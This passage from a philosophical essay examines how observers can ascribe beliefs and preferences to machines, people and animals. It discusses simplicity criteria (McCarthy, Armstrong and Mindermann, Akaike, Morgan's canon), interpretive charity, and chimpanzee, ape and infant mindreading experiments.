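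Similarly, a sensible pair of planner P and reward function R, which produces the policy π, has a rival of nearly the same complexity. Let −P be the planner that treats each reward function as P treats its negative. Then −P(−R) = P(R) = π, so the pair (−P, −R) produces the same behavior. If the sensible account is that a woman wants to stay dry and is fairly good at it, the rival account is that she wants to get wet but tends to act in ways that keep her dry.

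Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it must describe human bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seemed to be greater for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes within one person over time, so the policy alone doesn't settle them. These arguments are plausible but informal, and the theorem about the absurd pairs doesn't depend on them.

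Pairs of nearly the same complexity can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves the weight of a hypothesis, a difference of 10 bits makes one pair about 1,000 times as likely as another. In an ordinary programming language, reversing a sensible pair takes a couple of extra minus signs, so simplicity would slightly favour the sensible version. But a language with a short word for "minimise" and a long one for "maximise" could favour the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. They therefore restrict the theorem to languages in which the instructions for building the absurd pairs are short. In those languages, any small advantage for the sensible pair comes from the choice of language, not from the person's behaviour.

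### What carries over to beliefs

A planner has to contain a person's errors, and these include false beliefs. To work out what the person believes, an observer therefore has to divide the planner further, into beliefs and a rule of choice. This leaves him more possible ascriptions to choose from than he had with preferences alone.

The absurd pairs have counterparts among ascriptions of belief. The person who wants nothing corresponds to the empty ascription with a rule of choice that lists every action. McCarthy's formula would favor this ascription unless the observer keeps the rule of choice fixed. The person who wants to do exactly what he does corresponds to a machine that believes only "I am in state 17" and wants to follow its own table. The swapped thermostat resembles the reversed pair, except that its rule of choice is sensible and its belief about heating is odd.

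McCarthy's other criteria exclude some of these. Criterion 2.4 requires the machine to do what it believes will achieve its goals, which rules out self-defeating agents and does not count in favor of an agent without goals. But the agent that wants to do exactly what it does satisfies 2.4 perfectly. Counting beliefs would exclude this agent if the observer had to list a separate goal for each situation, since 2.4 treats goals as beliefs, but not if he could put all the goals into one long sentence.

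Armstrong and Mindermann call requirements like 2.4 normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation could supply. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about each other's preferences and irrationality, and simplicity and observation wouldn't be enough to produce that agreement.

This weakens McCarthy's argument from our acquaintances. Two friends who both assume that people like to stay dry will agree about the woman with the umbrella, even if her behaviour doesn't rule out other ascriptions. The absence of puzzling ambiguities shows that we start from similar assumptions, but it isn't evidence that behaviour and economy alone pick out one ascription.

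### One machine with two interpretations

Armstrong and Mindermann consider only what an agent does, whereas McCarthy also wants to account for changes in its internal state. Looking inside the machine might settle which ascription is correct.

The test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* requires that when an input changes the machine's internal state, the probabilities that the state stands for change according to Bayes' rule. But the interpretation also includes the goal and the world that these probabilities are about, and that world doesn't have to resemble the real one. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system together with an interpretation, so one machine with two interpretations would count as two agents.

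In the paper's example, the machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which changes with each input. The machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. The paper interprets m as the probability the machine assigns to one of two hidden states of the world, and the outputs as the best choices in a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978.

The definition also allows an interpretation on which the machine is never unsure of anything, whereas on the other interpretation it is usually unsure which of two states the world is in. Suppose the machine is certain that the world contains a pointer at position m, and that each input moves the pointer exactly as it changes m. Suppose also that its goal is to output 1 when the pointer is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Its beliefs then change correctly, because anyone who was certain of the pointer's position and saw the input would be certain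 of the new position. Its outputs are also the best available for this goal.

The same method works for any machine whose inputs completely determine its state changes. Economy still helps somewhat in choosing between the interpretations, because a world with two hidden states is simpler than one with infinitely many pointer positions. The pointer interpretation also requires the observer to write out the machine's rule for changing m, which follows from Bayes' rule in the other interpretation.

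### Quine and Davidson on indeterminacy

Philosophers had already raised the same problem about people. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist translates it as "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit the same occasions, since every rabbit has parts. The linguist could point and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but he would first have to translate "same", and he could adjust that translation to suit either answer. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and still disagree, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

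Quine took a similar view of beliefs. Jago quotes a passage in which he says that often even someone who knows all the circumstances can't say whether an ascription is true or false. Quine thought that a strict description of the world would describe people only by their physical make-up and behaviour, but that in practice we can't do without talk of beliefs.

Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's ideas, showed that we can explain the same remark by ascribing different beliefs if we also interpret its words differently. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion admires the handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but the shorter one is farther back on a yawl.) He may have misjudged where the shorter mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. This limits criterion 2.5, which counts a machine's assertions among its beliefs, because the observer must first decide what the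 assertions mean.

Davidson thought the remaining indeterminacy was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. This seems right for some ascriptions. If there is a gap between a door and its frame exactly when the door is open, it doesn't matter whether a sensor believes "The door is open" or "There is a gap". McCarthy could accept any number of such alternatives, since he denies only that there are radically different ones. But the ascriptions to the woman with the umbrella differ radically, and the difference would matter to someone deciding whether to buy her a raincoat as a present.

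### Charity

Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, which says an interpreter should assume that most of a speaker's beliefs are true, as far as the interpreter can tell. In 1974 David Lewis proposed a version that allows more easily for mistakes. In his version, the interpreter should ascribe to people the beliefs and desires they ought to have, given their evidence and upbringing. If we would have been fooled in someone's place, we should expect that they were too.

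If the woman has just heard a forecast of rain, she ought to believe that it will rain. Since we can ascribe this belief without relying on her choice, we can use the choice to infer something about what she wants.

Charity also supports the usual ascription to the thermostat over the swapped one. In a room at 18 degrees, the usual ascription consists of true beliefs and an ordinary goal, while the swapped one includes two false beliefs, that the temperature is 20 degrees and that heating cools the room. McCarthy's criteria don't include a preference for true beliefs. Criterion 2.2 comes closest, since it is a preference for beliefs that arise from observation, and a dial that the owner turns doesn't observe the room. But the thermostat receives information from both the dial and the thermometer. Treating only the thermometer as observing the temperature means assuming that the machine's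 beliefs are about what its parts reliably measure, which is already a form of charity.

Charity can't replace economy, because maximizing agreement with our own beliefs would mean ascribing to a thermostat the belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Economy excludes this belief, but charity still helps to choose between equally economical ascriptions.

Charity can also favour the less useful of two ascriptions. To ascribe true beliefs to the thermostats with backward metal strips, we should say that they want a hot room hotter, which doesn't help the repairer. Lewis's version of charity can favour the repairer's ascription, because it applies to desires as well as beliefs and a thermostat ought not to want an overheated room.

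Lewis was confident that the right constraints would leave only one solution. He wrote that if someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions that differed in substance, this would show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. That may be a good way to do research, but it isn't evidence that only one solution exists, because it treats every counterexample as a reason to add another constraint.

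### Choosing the most general beliefs

For simple formal agents, one can prove when a criterion leaves only one ascription. In *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest two criteria for choosing between models and show that these criteria lead to a unique choice under certain conditions.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's work on predicting actions shows how much depends on such conditions. In it, they look for the most general belief assignment, the one with as many plausible worlds as the behaviour allows.

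Brafman and Tennenholtz first restrict how beliefs may change. If new information leaves open some of the worlds an agent considered plausible, the agent must go on considering exactly those worlds plausible, apart from changes made by its own actions. They call such beliefs admissible. If the agent also remembers all its earlier states, an observer can derive its beliefs in every state from one ranking of the possible starting points, so he only has to choose that ranking. The restriction also loses very little generality. They show that if an observer can ascribe beliefs to an agent at the start, and again whenever new information contradicts what it considered plausible, he can ascribe admissible beliefs to it throughout.

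They also assume what decision theorists call the sure-thing principle. If an agent prefers one plan to another when it considers one set of worlds plausible, and also when it considers a second set plausible, it should prefer that plan when it considers both sets plausible. The principle suggests why there should be a single most general assignment, because an observer could combine all the sets that fit the behaviour and the combination would fit too.

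This reasoning works for an agent that uses maximin and chooses the plan with the best worst case. It can fail for an agent that chooses the best average, if the sets overlap. Suppose a can is at A, B or C, and a robot chooses the first of two plans with these utilities:

| | Can at A | Can at B | Can at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the robot uses maximin, Plan 1 is better when all three positions are plausible, because Plan 1's worst result is 1 and Plan 2's is 0. The most general ascription is therefore that the robot has no idea where the can is.

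If the robot uses averages, Plan 1 is better by 2.5 to 2 when only A and B are plausible, and also when only B and C are. But when all three are plausible, Plan 2 is better by 2.67 to 2. The observer can therefore ascribe to the robot either the belief that the can is not at C or the belief that the can is not at A, and he can't make either ascription more general. Brafman and Tennenholtz allow for this, since they claim only that their algorithm finds the most general assignment if there is one.

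Under McCarthy's test for individual beliefs, the robot has no belief about where the can is, since the two ascriptions agree on nothing about its location. This result is strange because a robot with no such belief would have chosen Plan 2.

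## Whether simplicity is a reason to think an ascription true

An observer who has found the most economical ascription may still ask why he should believe it. Suppose one ascription gives a dog three beliefs, another gives it thirty, and both account for everything the dog has done. The observer might prefer the shorter ascription because it is easier to remember and use, because he expects it to predict the dog's behavior better, or because he thinks the dog has those three beliefs and no others.

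A claim can be useful without being true. For example, "The sun goes round the Earth once a day" is convenient and predicts sunrise well, but it is false.

### Caution and boldness in McCarthy

McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs all concern the observer's limits, so they mainly support parsimony as a convenience. But in the abstract of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he describes such ascriptions as "sometimes correct if done conservatively", and "correct" suggests that they can be true as well as useful.

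Behavioural definitions are cautious because they postulate no unobservable inner states. In a note to the same paper, McCarthy seems to recommend the opposite. He thinks the history of science favours boldness about unobserved structure over "positivistic timidity", provided that scientists are willing to take back their mistakes. He imagines a determined behaviourist trying to understand an electronic computer. The behaviourist would fail if he defined each of its qualities by what the computer does. To make predictions he could check, he would have to postulate a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure, and input and output all at once.

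This advice is compatible with the economy criterion, because all these parts help to explain what the computer does. But it affects how an observer should look for an economical ascription. If he began by ascribing no beliefs and added them one at a time, keeping only those that immediately explained something new, he might stop too early, because a memory explains very little without an arithmetic unit to use what it stores. It is safer to start with a bold ascription that works and then remove whatever is redundant.

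In *Ascriptionism*, McCarthy claims that things have beliefs only in the sense that we can usefully ascribe beliefs to them. On this view, economy and truth are closely connected. The thermostat has no belief about Waterloo because ascribing one would be useless, and there is no further fact for the observer to get wrong.

McCarthy compares belief to entropy and momentum, which physicists can't observe directly but which help them make sense of what they observe. The comparison doesn't establish his view, because most people would say that a falling rock has momentum whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so, and a realist can say the same about a dog's beliefs.

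### Leaving out a belief and denying it

Ockham's razor is the principle that we shouldn't postulate more than we need. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, Elliott Sober (2018) distinguishes a "razor of silence" from a "razor of denial". If we have evidence for A but none for B, we leave B open under the razor of silence and conclude that B is false under the razor of denial.

Leaving a belief out of an ascription is easy to justify. Whatever the evidence, "The dog believes that there is a bone under the bush" is at least as probable as "The dog believes that there is a bone under the bush and that its owner buried it", because the second statement includes the first.

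Denying that a subject has a further belief takes more argument than simply not ascribing it. Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* illustrates this with a basket of apples. The basket can't be less likely to contain at least one apple than to contain at least two, but the laws of probability don't make exactly one apple more likely than exactly two.

McCarthy's rule is a razor of denial, because an observer who leaves a sentence out of the belief predicate is committed to saying that the machine doesn't believe it.

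We have good grounds for denying that a thermostat has a belief about Waterloo, because we know how thermostats work and that nothing in them carries information about battles. We often don't know enough about animals to rule out a belief in this way. Sober argues that to treat simpler minds as more probable in advance, we would need either data on how common they are or a well-supported theory.

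### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett tried to connect simplicity with truth in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". He describes a picture made of ten rows of 90 dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones, and so on. Copying the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but stating the pattern takes far fewer.

Now suppose a quarter of the dots, chosen at random, are the wrong colour. With an efficient code, the corrections take about 730 bits, so describing the pattern and its corrections can still take fewer bits than the full copy. If half the dots are wrong, using the pattern doesn't shorten the description at all. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete copy, even if nobody has found that description.

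Dennett thinks of beliefs as patterns in behaviour. An observer who ascribes beliefs will make some mistakes, but the beliefs are real if the ascription still shortens the description of what the person does. Two observers may find different patterns in the same person, with one accepting more mistakes in exchange for a simpler account. He allows that both patterns may be real and that there may be no deeper fact about which observer is right. He calls his position a mild form of realism.

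A stricter realist, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, holds that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, so an ascription isn't true just because it shortens a description of behaviour. Saying that the sun goes round the Earth shortens a long list of sunrises, and the regularity in the list is real, but no such motion causes it. Similarly, ascribing beliefs to Block's talking machine would shorten a description of its conversations, although the machine produces each reply by looking it up in a table.

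Dennett can answer that the pattern in the machine's conversation is there for anyone to use, but the realist wants to know what produces it. When a short description fits much of a system's behavior, that is evidence of something orderly inside it, but much weaker evidence that the system has a separate inner state for each belief we ascribe.

### Simplicity and prediction

There is a more precise argument that simplicity helps with prediction. Many models have adjustable numbers, called parameters, which we set to fit the data. A model with more parameters can fit the data more closely, but some of what it fits is chance variation that won't recur in new data.

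In the 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved a theorem that shows how large a penalty to apply. Under fairly general assumptions, an unbiased estimate of how well a model M will predict new data is

log Pr(data | L(M)) − k,

where L(M) is the model with its parameters set to the values that make the data most probable, and k is the number of parameters. The score therefore rewards a model for fitting the data and takes off one point for each parameter.

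For example, suppose an owner leaves a dog with a forbidden biscuit 200 times, watching it on 100 occasions and turning his back on the other 100. One model says that the dog has the same chance of eating the biscuit either way. It has one parameter. The other allows a different chance in each case, as we would expect if the dog's beliefs about being watched affected what it did. It has two. Higher scores are better:

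| Biscuits eaten while watched | Biscuits eaten while unwatched | Score with one chance | Score with two chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 52 | −139.6 | −140.5 |
| 40 | 60 | −139.6 | −136.6 |

In the first row, the second parameter improves the fit by only 0.2, which is less than the penalty for adding it. In the second row, it improves the fit by 4, which exceeds the penalty, so the observer should expect the more complex model to predict better. Akaike's score can therefore compare models that explain different amounts, unlike McCarthy's formula.

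A better score doesn't mean that a model is more likely to be true. The model with two chances includes the possibility that they are equal, so it can't be less probable than the model with one. If the dog's real chances were 49% and 51%, the simpler model would be strictly false, yet it would usually predict better after so few trials. Sober therefore treats models as instruments for prediction. He is more of a realist about a fitted model, L(M), because the same score estimates how close it is to the truth.

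He adds that this attitude to models doesn't make beliefs fictional. A researcher can treat a model of lung cancer as a useful simplification without doubting that smoking or asbestos exists. But the theorem doesn't show that beliefs exist either, since it only applies to comparisons among the models we supply.

### When an inner state saves links

Sometimes an observer can make a model simpler by adding an inner state. Thirst is a standard example in psychology. A rat may have gone without water, eaten dry food or received an injection of salt. It may then drink more, press a bar for water more often or put up with a bitter taste. Linking each of the three causes directly to each of the three effects takes nine links. Adding thirst as an inner state reduces the number to six, because each cause needs only a link to thirst and each effect only a link from it.

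In general, n stimuli linked directly to m responses need n × m links, while one inner state between them needs n + m:

| Stimuli and responses | Direct links | Links through one inner state | Links saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | 15 |

With only one stimulus or one response, positing an inner state always adds a link. This fits McCarthy's view that we don't need to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it. A belief like Fido's about the bone can save many links, because many stimuli can produce it and it can lead to many responses.

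McCarthy's formula doesn't measure this saving, because it treats the inner belief only as an addition. The observer sees the saving only if he also counts the rules that connect the belief to what the dog perceives and does.

The model with fewer links also makes riskier predictions. Suppose the strengths of the links multiply along each path. If dry food makes the rat twice as thirsty as the salt injection does, it must have twice the effect on both drinking and bar-pressing. With direct links, the two ratios could be anything. An observer therefore shouldn't prefer the inner state just because it needs fewer links, since the rat's behaviour may show that no single state connects these causes and effects.

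Even if the prediction succeeds, the inner state needn't be a belief. Thirst isn't a belief, and a pressure gauge between several pumps and several valves would reduce the number of links in the same way. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* adds the condition that terms such as "belief" and "desire" should unify facts that a description of the mechanism doesn't unify. The case for using mental terms is much stronger when thousands of mechanisms produce the pattern than when one mechanism produces all of it, because we can describe a single mechanism instead.

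With one stimulus and one response, counting links or checking ratios can't settle whether there is an inner state because, as Sober points out, the same frequencies fit a direct link, a chain with one inner state and a chain with two. One stimulus with two responses is more informative. If the stimulus causes each response directly, then once we know the stimulus, learning that one response occurred doesn't help us predict the other. If both responses come from a variable inner state, it may still help. *Black box inference* (1998) proposed an empirical test for when to postulate inner states and applied it to conditioning and to chimpanzees.

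### Morgan's canon

Comparative psychologists have argued about parsimony for more than a century. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if one lower on the psychological scale would explain it. This rule is known as Morgan's canon.

Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn the trick by pushing his head through the railings in various places until he happened to lift the latch. Trial and error was enough to explain the trick, though a visitor might have thought that Tony understood how latches work.

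Morgan's canon ranks kinds of mental faculty, whereas McCarthy's rule ranks sets of beliefs. A chimpanzee's behaviour, for example, could be explained by 20 separate habits or by one belief about what another chimpanzee has seen. Morgan's canon favours the habits, however many there are, because they are lower on the scale. If each habit counts as a belief about what to do in some situation, a preference for fewer beliefs favours the second explanation. McCarthy's formula doesn't rank the two explanations, since neither set of beliefs contains the other.

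*Morgan's canon* (2019) reports that people have mistaken the canon for a general law of parsimony since 1896. Morgan made clear in 1903 that the canon doesn't rule out a higher process if we have independent evidence that the animal has it.

The canon is hard to justify in terms of prediction. Sober observes that Akaike's penalty depends on how many parameters a model has, not on whether they stand for higher or lower faculties. He suggests replacing the canon with a narrower rule. If two models fit equally well and differ only in that one adds beliefs about other minds, we should prefer the one without them. But if including such beliefs lets us use fewer parameters overall, parsimony favours including them.

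*Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* proposes that researchers can use judgements about the simplicity of mental processes to think of new hypotheses to test, but shouldn't use them to decide which hypothesis is right.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

In 2000 and 2001, Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published experiments on whether chimpanzees know what others see. They put a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of a room, with food between them. Dominant chimpanzees don't tolerate subordinates taking food they want, so a subordinate has a reason to go for food that the dominant doesn't know about.

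The researchers compared how often subordinates took the food in different conditions:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Food behind an opaque barrier, or in the open | They took the food behind the barrier more often |
| Food behind a transparent barrier, or in the open | They did not prefer the food behind the barrier |
| Only the subordinate watched someone hide the food, or both watched | They took it more often if the dominant had not watched |
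| A different dominant had watched, or the present one had | They took it more often if the present dominant had not watched |

Hare and colleagues concluded that subordinate chimpanzees form beliefs about what the dominant has and hasn't seen. They were ascribing to chimpanzees what psychologists call mindreading, which is forming beliefs about another's mind.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli failed to reproduce the basic result in 2002. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello reproduced it in 2007 and argued that the earlier team had placed the two pieces of food too close together.

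Even if we accept the result, Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk offer another way to explain it. A subordinate might follow a rule such as "Leave food alone if this dominant was facing it". A mindreader would have to start from the same evidence, because a chimpanzee can tell what another sees only from the other's posture and gaze and from anything blocking its view. As Andrews (2016) explains in *Snipping or Editing?*, Povinelli and Vonk think every mindreader must therefore also be a behaviour-reader, with beliefs about minds as an extra step.

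Tomasello and Call reply that inventing a behaviour rule for each experiment is easy, but finding one rule for all of them is much harder. The single idea that subordinates know what the dominant has seen fits the results in every row of the table.

Both sides claim to have the simpler explanation because they count different things:

| What one counts | Behaviour-reading | Mindreading | Which is simpler |
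|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between what the chimpanzee sees and what it does | One, about behaviour | Two, about behaviour and minds | Behaviour-reading |
| Separate explanations for the experiments | Several | One | Mindreading |

If Povinelli and Vonk are right that a mindreader also needs all the behaviour rules, then the mindreader has all the behaviour-reader's beliefs and some extra ones, so their argument matches McCarthy's formula.

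Sober replies that a model doesn't have to include everything the animal has. Chimpanzees need energy to act, but a model of their beliefs needn't have a parameter for digestion. He compares a six-parameter model based on what subordinates believe about barriers and the dominant's presence with a two-parameter model based on what they believe the dominant has seen. By Akaike's criterion, the six-parameter model is better only if its extra parameters raise the log-likelihood by more than four, which means making the data at least 55 times as probable.

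To apply the criterion, Sober has to assume that the conditions of each experiment determine what a subordinate believes. Otherwise the researchers couldn't estimate how often it acts on a belief they can't observe. The comparison also depends on his choice of behaviour-reading model. Andrews argues that a chimpanzee could unify the rules with a concept such as "direct line of gaze", without thinking about minds. A model based on that concept might also need only two parameters, in which case Akaike's criterion would no longer favour mindreading.

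Melis and colleagues found that chimpanzees stealing food from a human competitor preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one. In another experiment, they preferred a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober suggests getting better evidence by giving the same chimpanzees both tests close together in time. Suppose 80% choose the opaque tunnel and 80% the quiet trapdoor. If the choices are independent, about 64% should make both. If one belief about what the competitor will notice guides both choices, the figure could be as high as 80%.

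A strong correlation would suggest some common cause, but that cause might be hunger or general alertness. Andrews adds that a behaviour-reader could connect sight and sound through the idea of being detected, since detection doesn't require a mind and even litmus paper detects things. Clatterbuck, in *Using Causal Models to Think about Mindreading*, concludes that model selection helps show the advantages of including inner states but doesn't provide a way to test for them.

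However, thinking of a behaviour rule that would fit the results gives sceptics no evidence that chimpanzees use it. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, argues that the experiments support mindreading and that the alternatives lack such support.

### Apes and false beliefs

If an ape can tell that someone has a false belief, it should expect him to act on that belief. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tested this in 2016 with chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. They showed the apes films and recorded their gaze with an eye tracker.

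In one film, an attacker in an ape costume hit a man and hid in one of two haystacks. The man went away, and the attacker ran off while he was gone. The man then came back with a stick and walked towards the space between the haystacks. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack as he approached, 20 looked first at the one where he should have thought the attacker was. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time. In a second experiment, the man was looking for a stone in one of two boxes, and 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where he should have thought it was. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

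The behaviour-reading alternative is that apes follow the rule "People look for things where they last saw them", which predicts the same looks without reference to the man's beliefs.

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test that might separate the two explanations. A chimpanzee wears two pairs of goggles and learns that it can see through one pair but not the other. It then has to decide whether to steal food from someone wearing one of the pairs. If it has never seen anyone else wear the goggles, it can't have learned how wearers behave by watching them, so it would have to apply its own experience to someone else.

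Kano, Krupenye and colleagues ran a version of this test in 2019 with 47 apes. The apes first explored a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. For some it was opaque, while others could see through it from close up. The apes then watched a film in which someone moved an object while a man was behind a barrier that looked the same. Those that had found the barrier opaque tended to expect the man to search in the wrong place, while the others did not.

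This is harder to explain with rules about behaviour, since both groups saw the same film. But Andrews's earlier objection to the goggles test also applies here. An animal might learn what it can't do while wearing opaque goggles and expect others to have the same difficulty, without forming any belief about what they see. An ape could similarly learn that it can't keep track of what is on the other side of an opaque barrier. However, the more such a rule has to cover, from seeing to losing track to searching in the wrong place, the more it resembles a belief about what someone else knows.

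### Infants

Researchers have had the same dispute about human infants. In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds a woman who had put a toy in one of two boxes. Someone then moved the toy without her knowledge. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box where it was now, as though they had expected her to make a mistake. Perner and Ruffman replied that the infants might simply expect people to look for things where they last saw them, the rule others later suggested for apes.

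In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra tested two-year-olds with a film much like the ones Krupenye and colleagues later made for apes. Seventeen of the 20 children looked first towards the place where the woman in the film would falsely believe an object to be.

This result hasn't held up well. In 2021, Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, repeated the study with 160 children in two laboratories, using the same film and following the original procedure as closely as they could. Only about half the children looked at the right place, even when they didn't need to consider a false belief to predict what the woman would do. Other teams also had trouble reproducing results from tests of this kind.

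The replication weakens the film as evidence for early mindreading, but it doesn't show that two-year-olds can't recognise false beliefs, because the film failed to make them anticipate even ordinary actions. It also leaves open Onishi and Baillargeon's finding, which relied on how long infants looked after the woman had reached. Nor does the replication support the simpler behaviour rule, because children who expected people to look for an object where they last saw it would also have looked at the right place.
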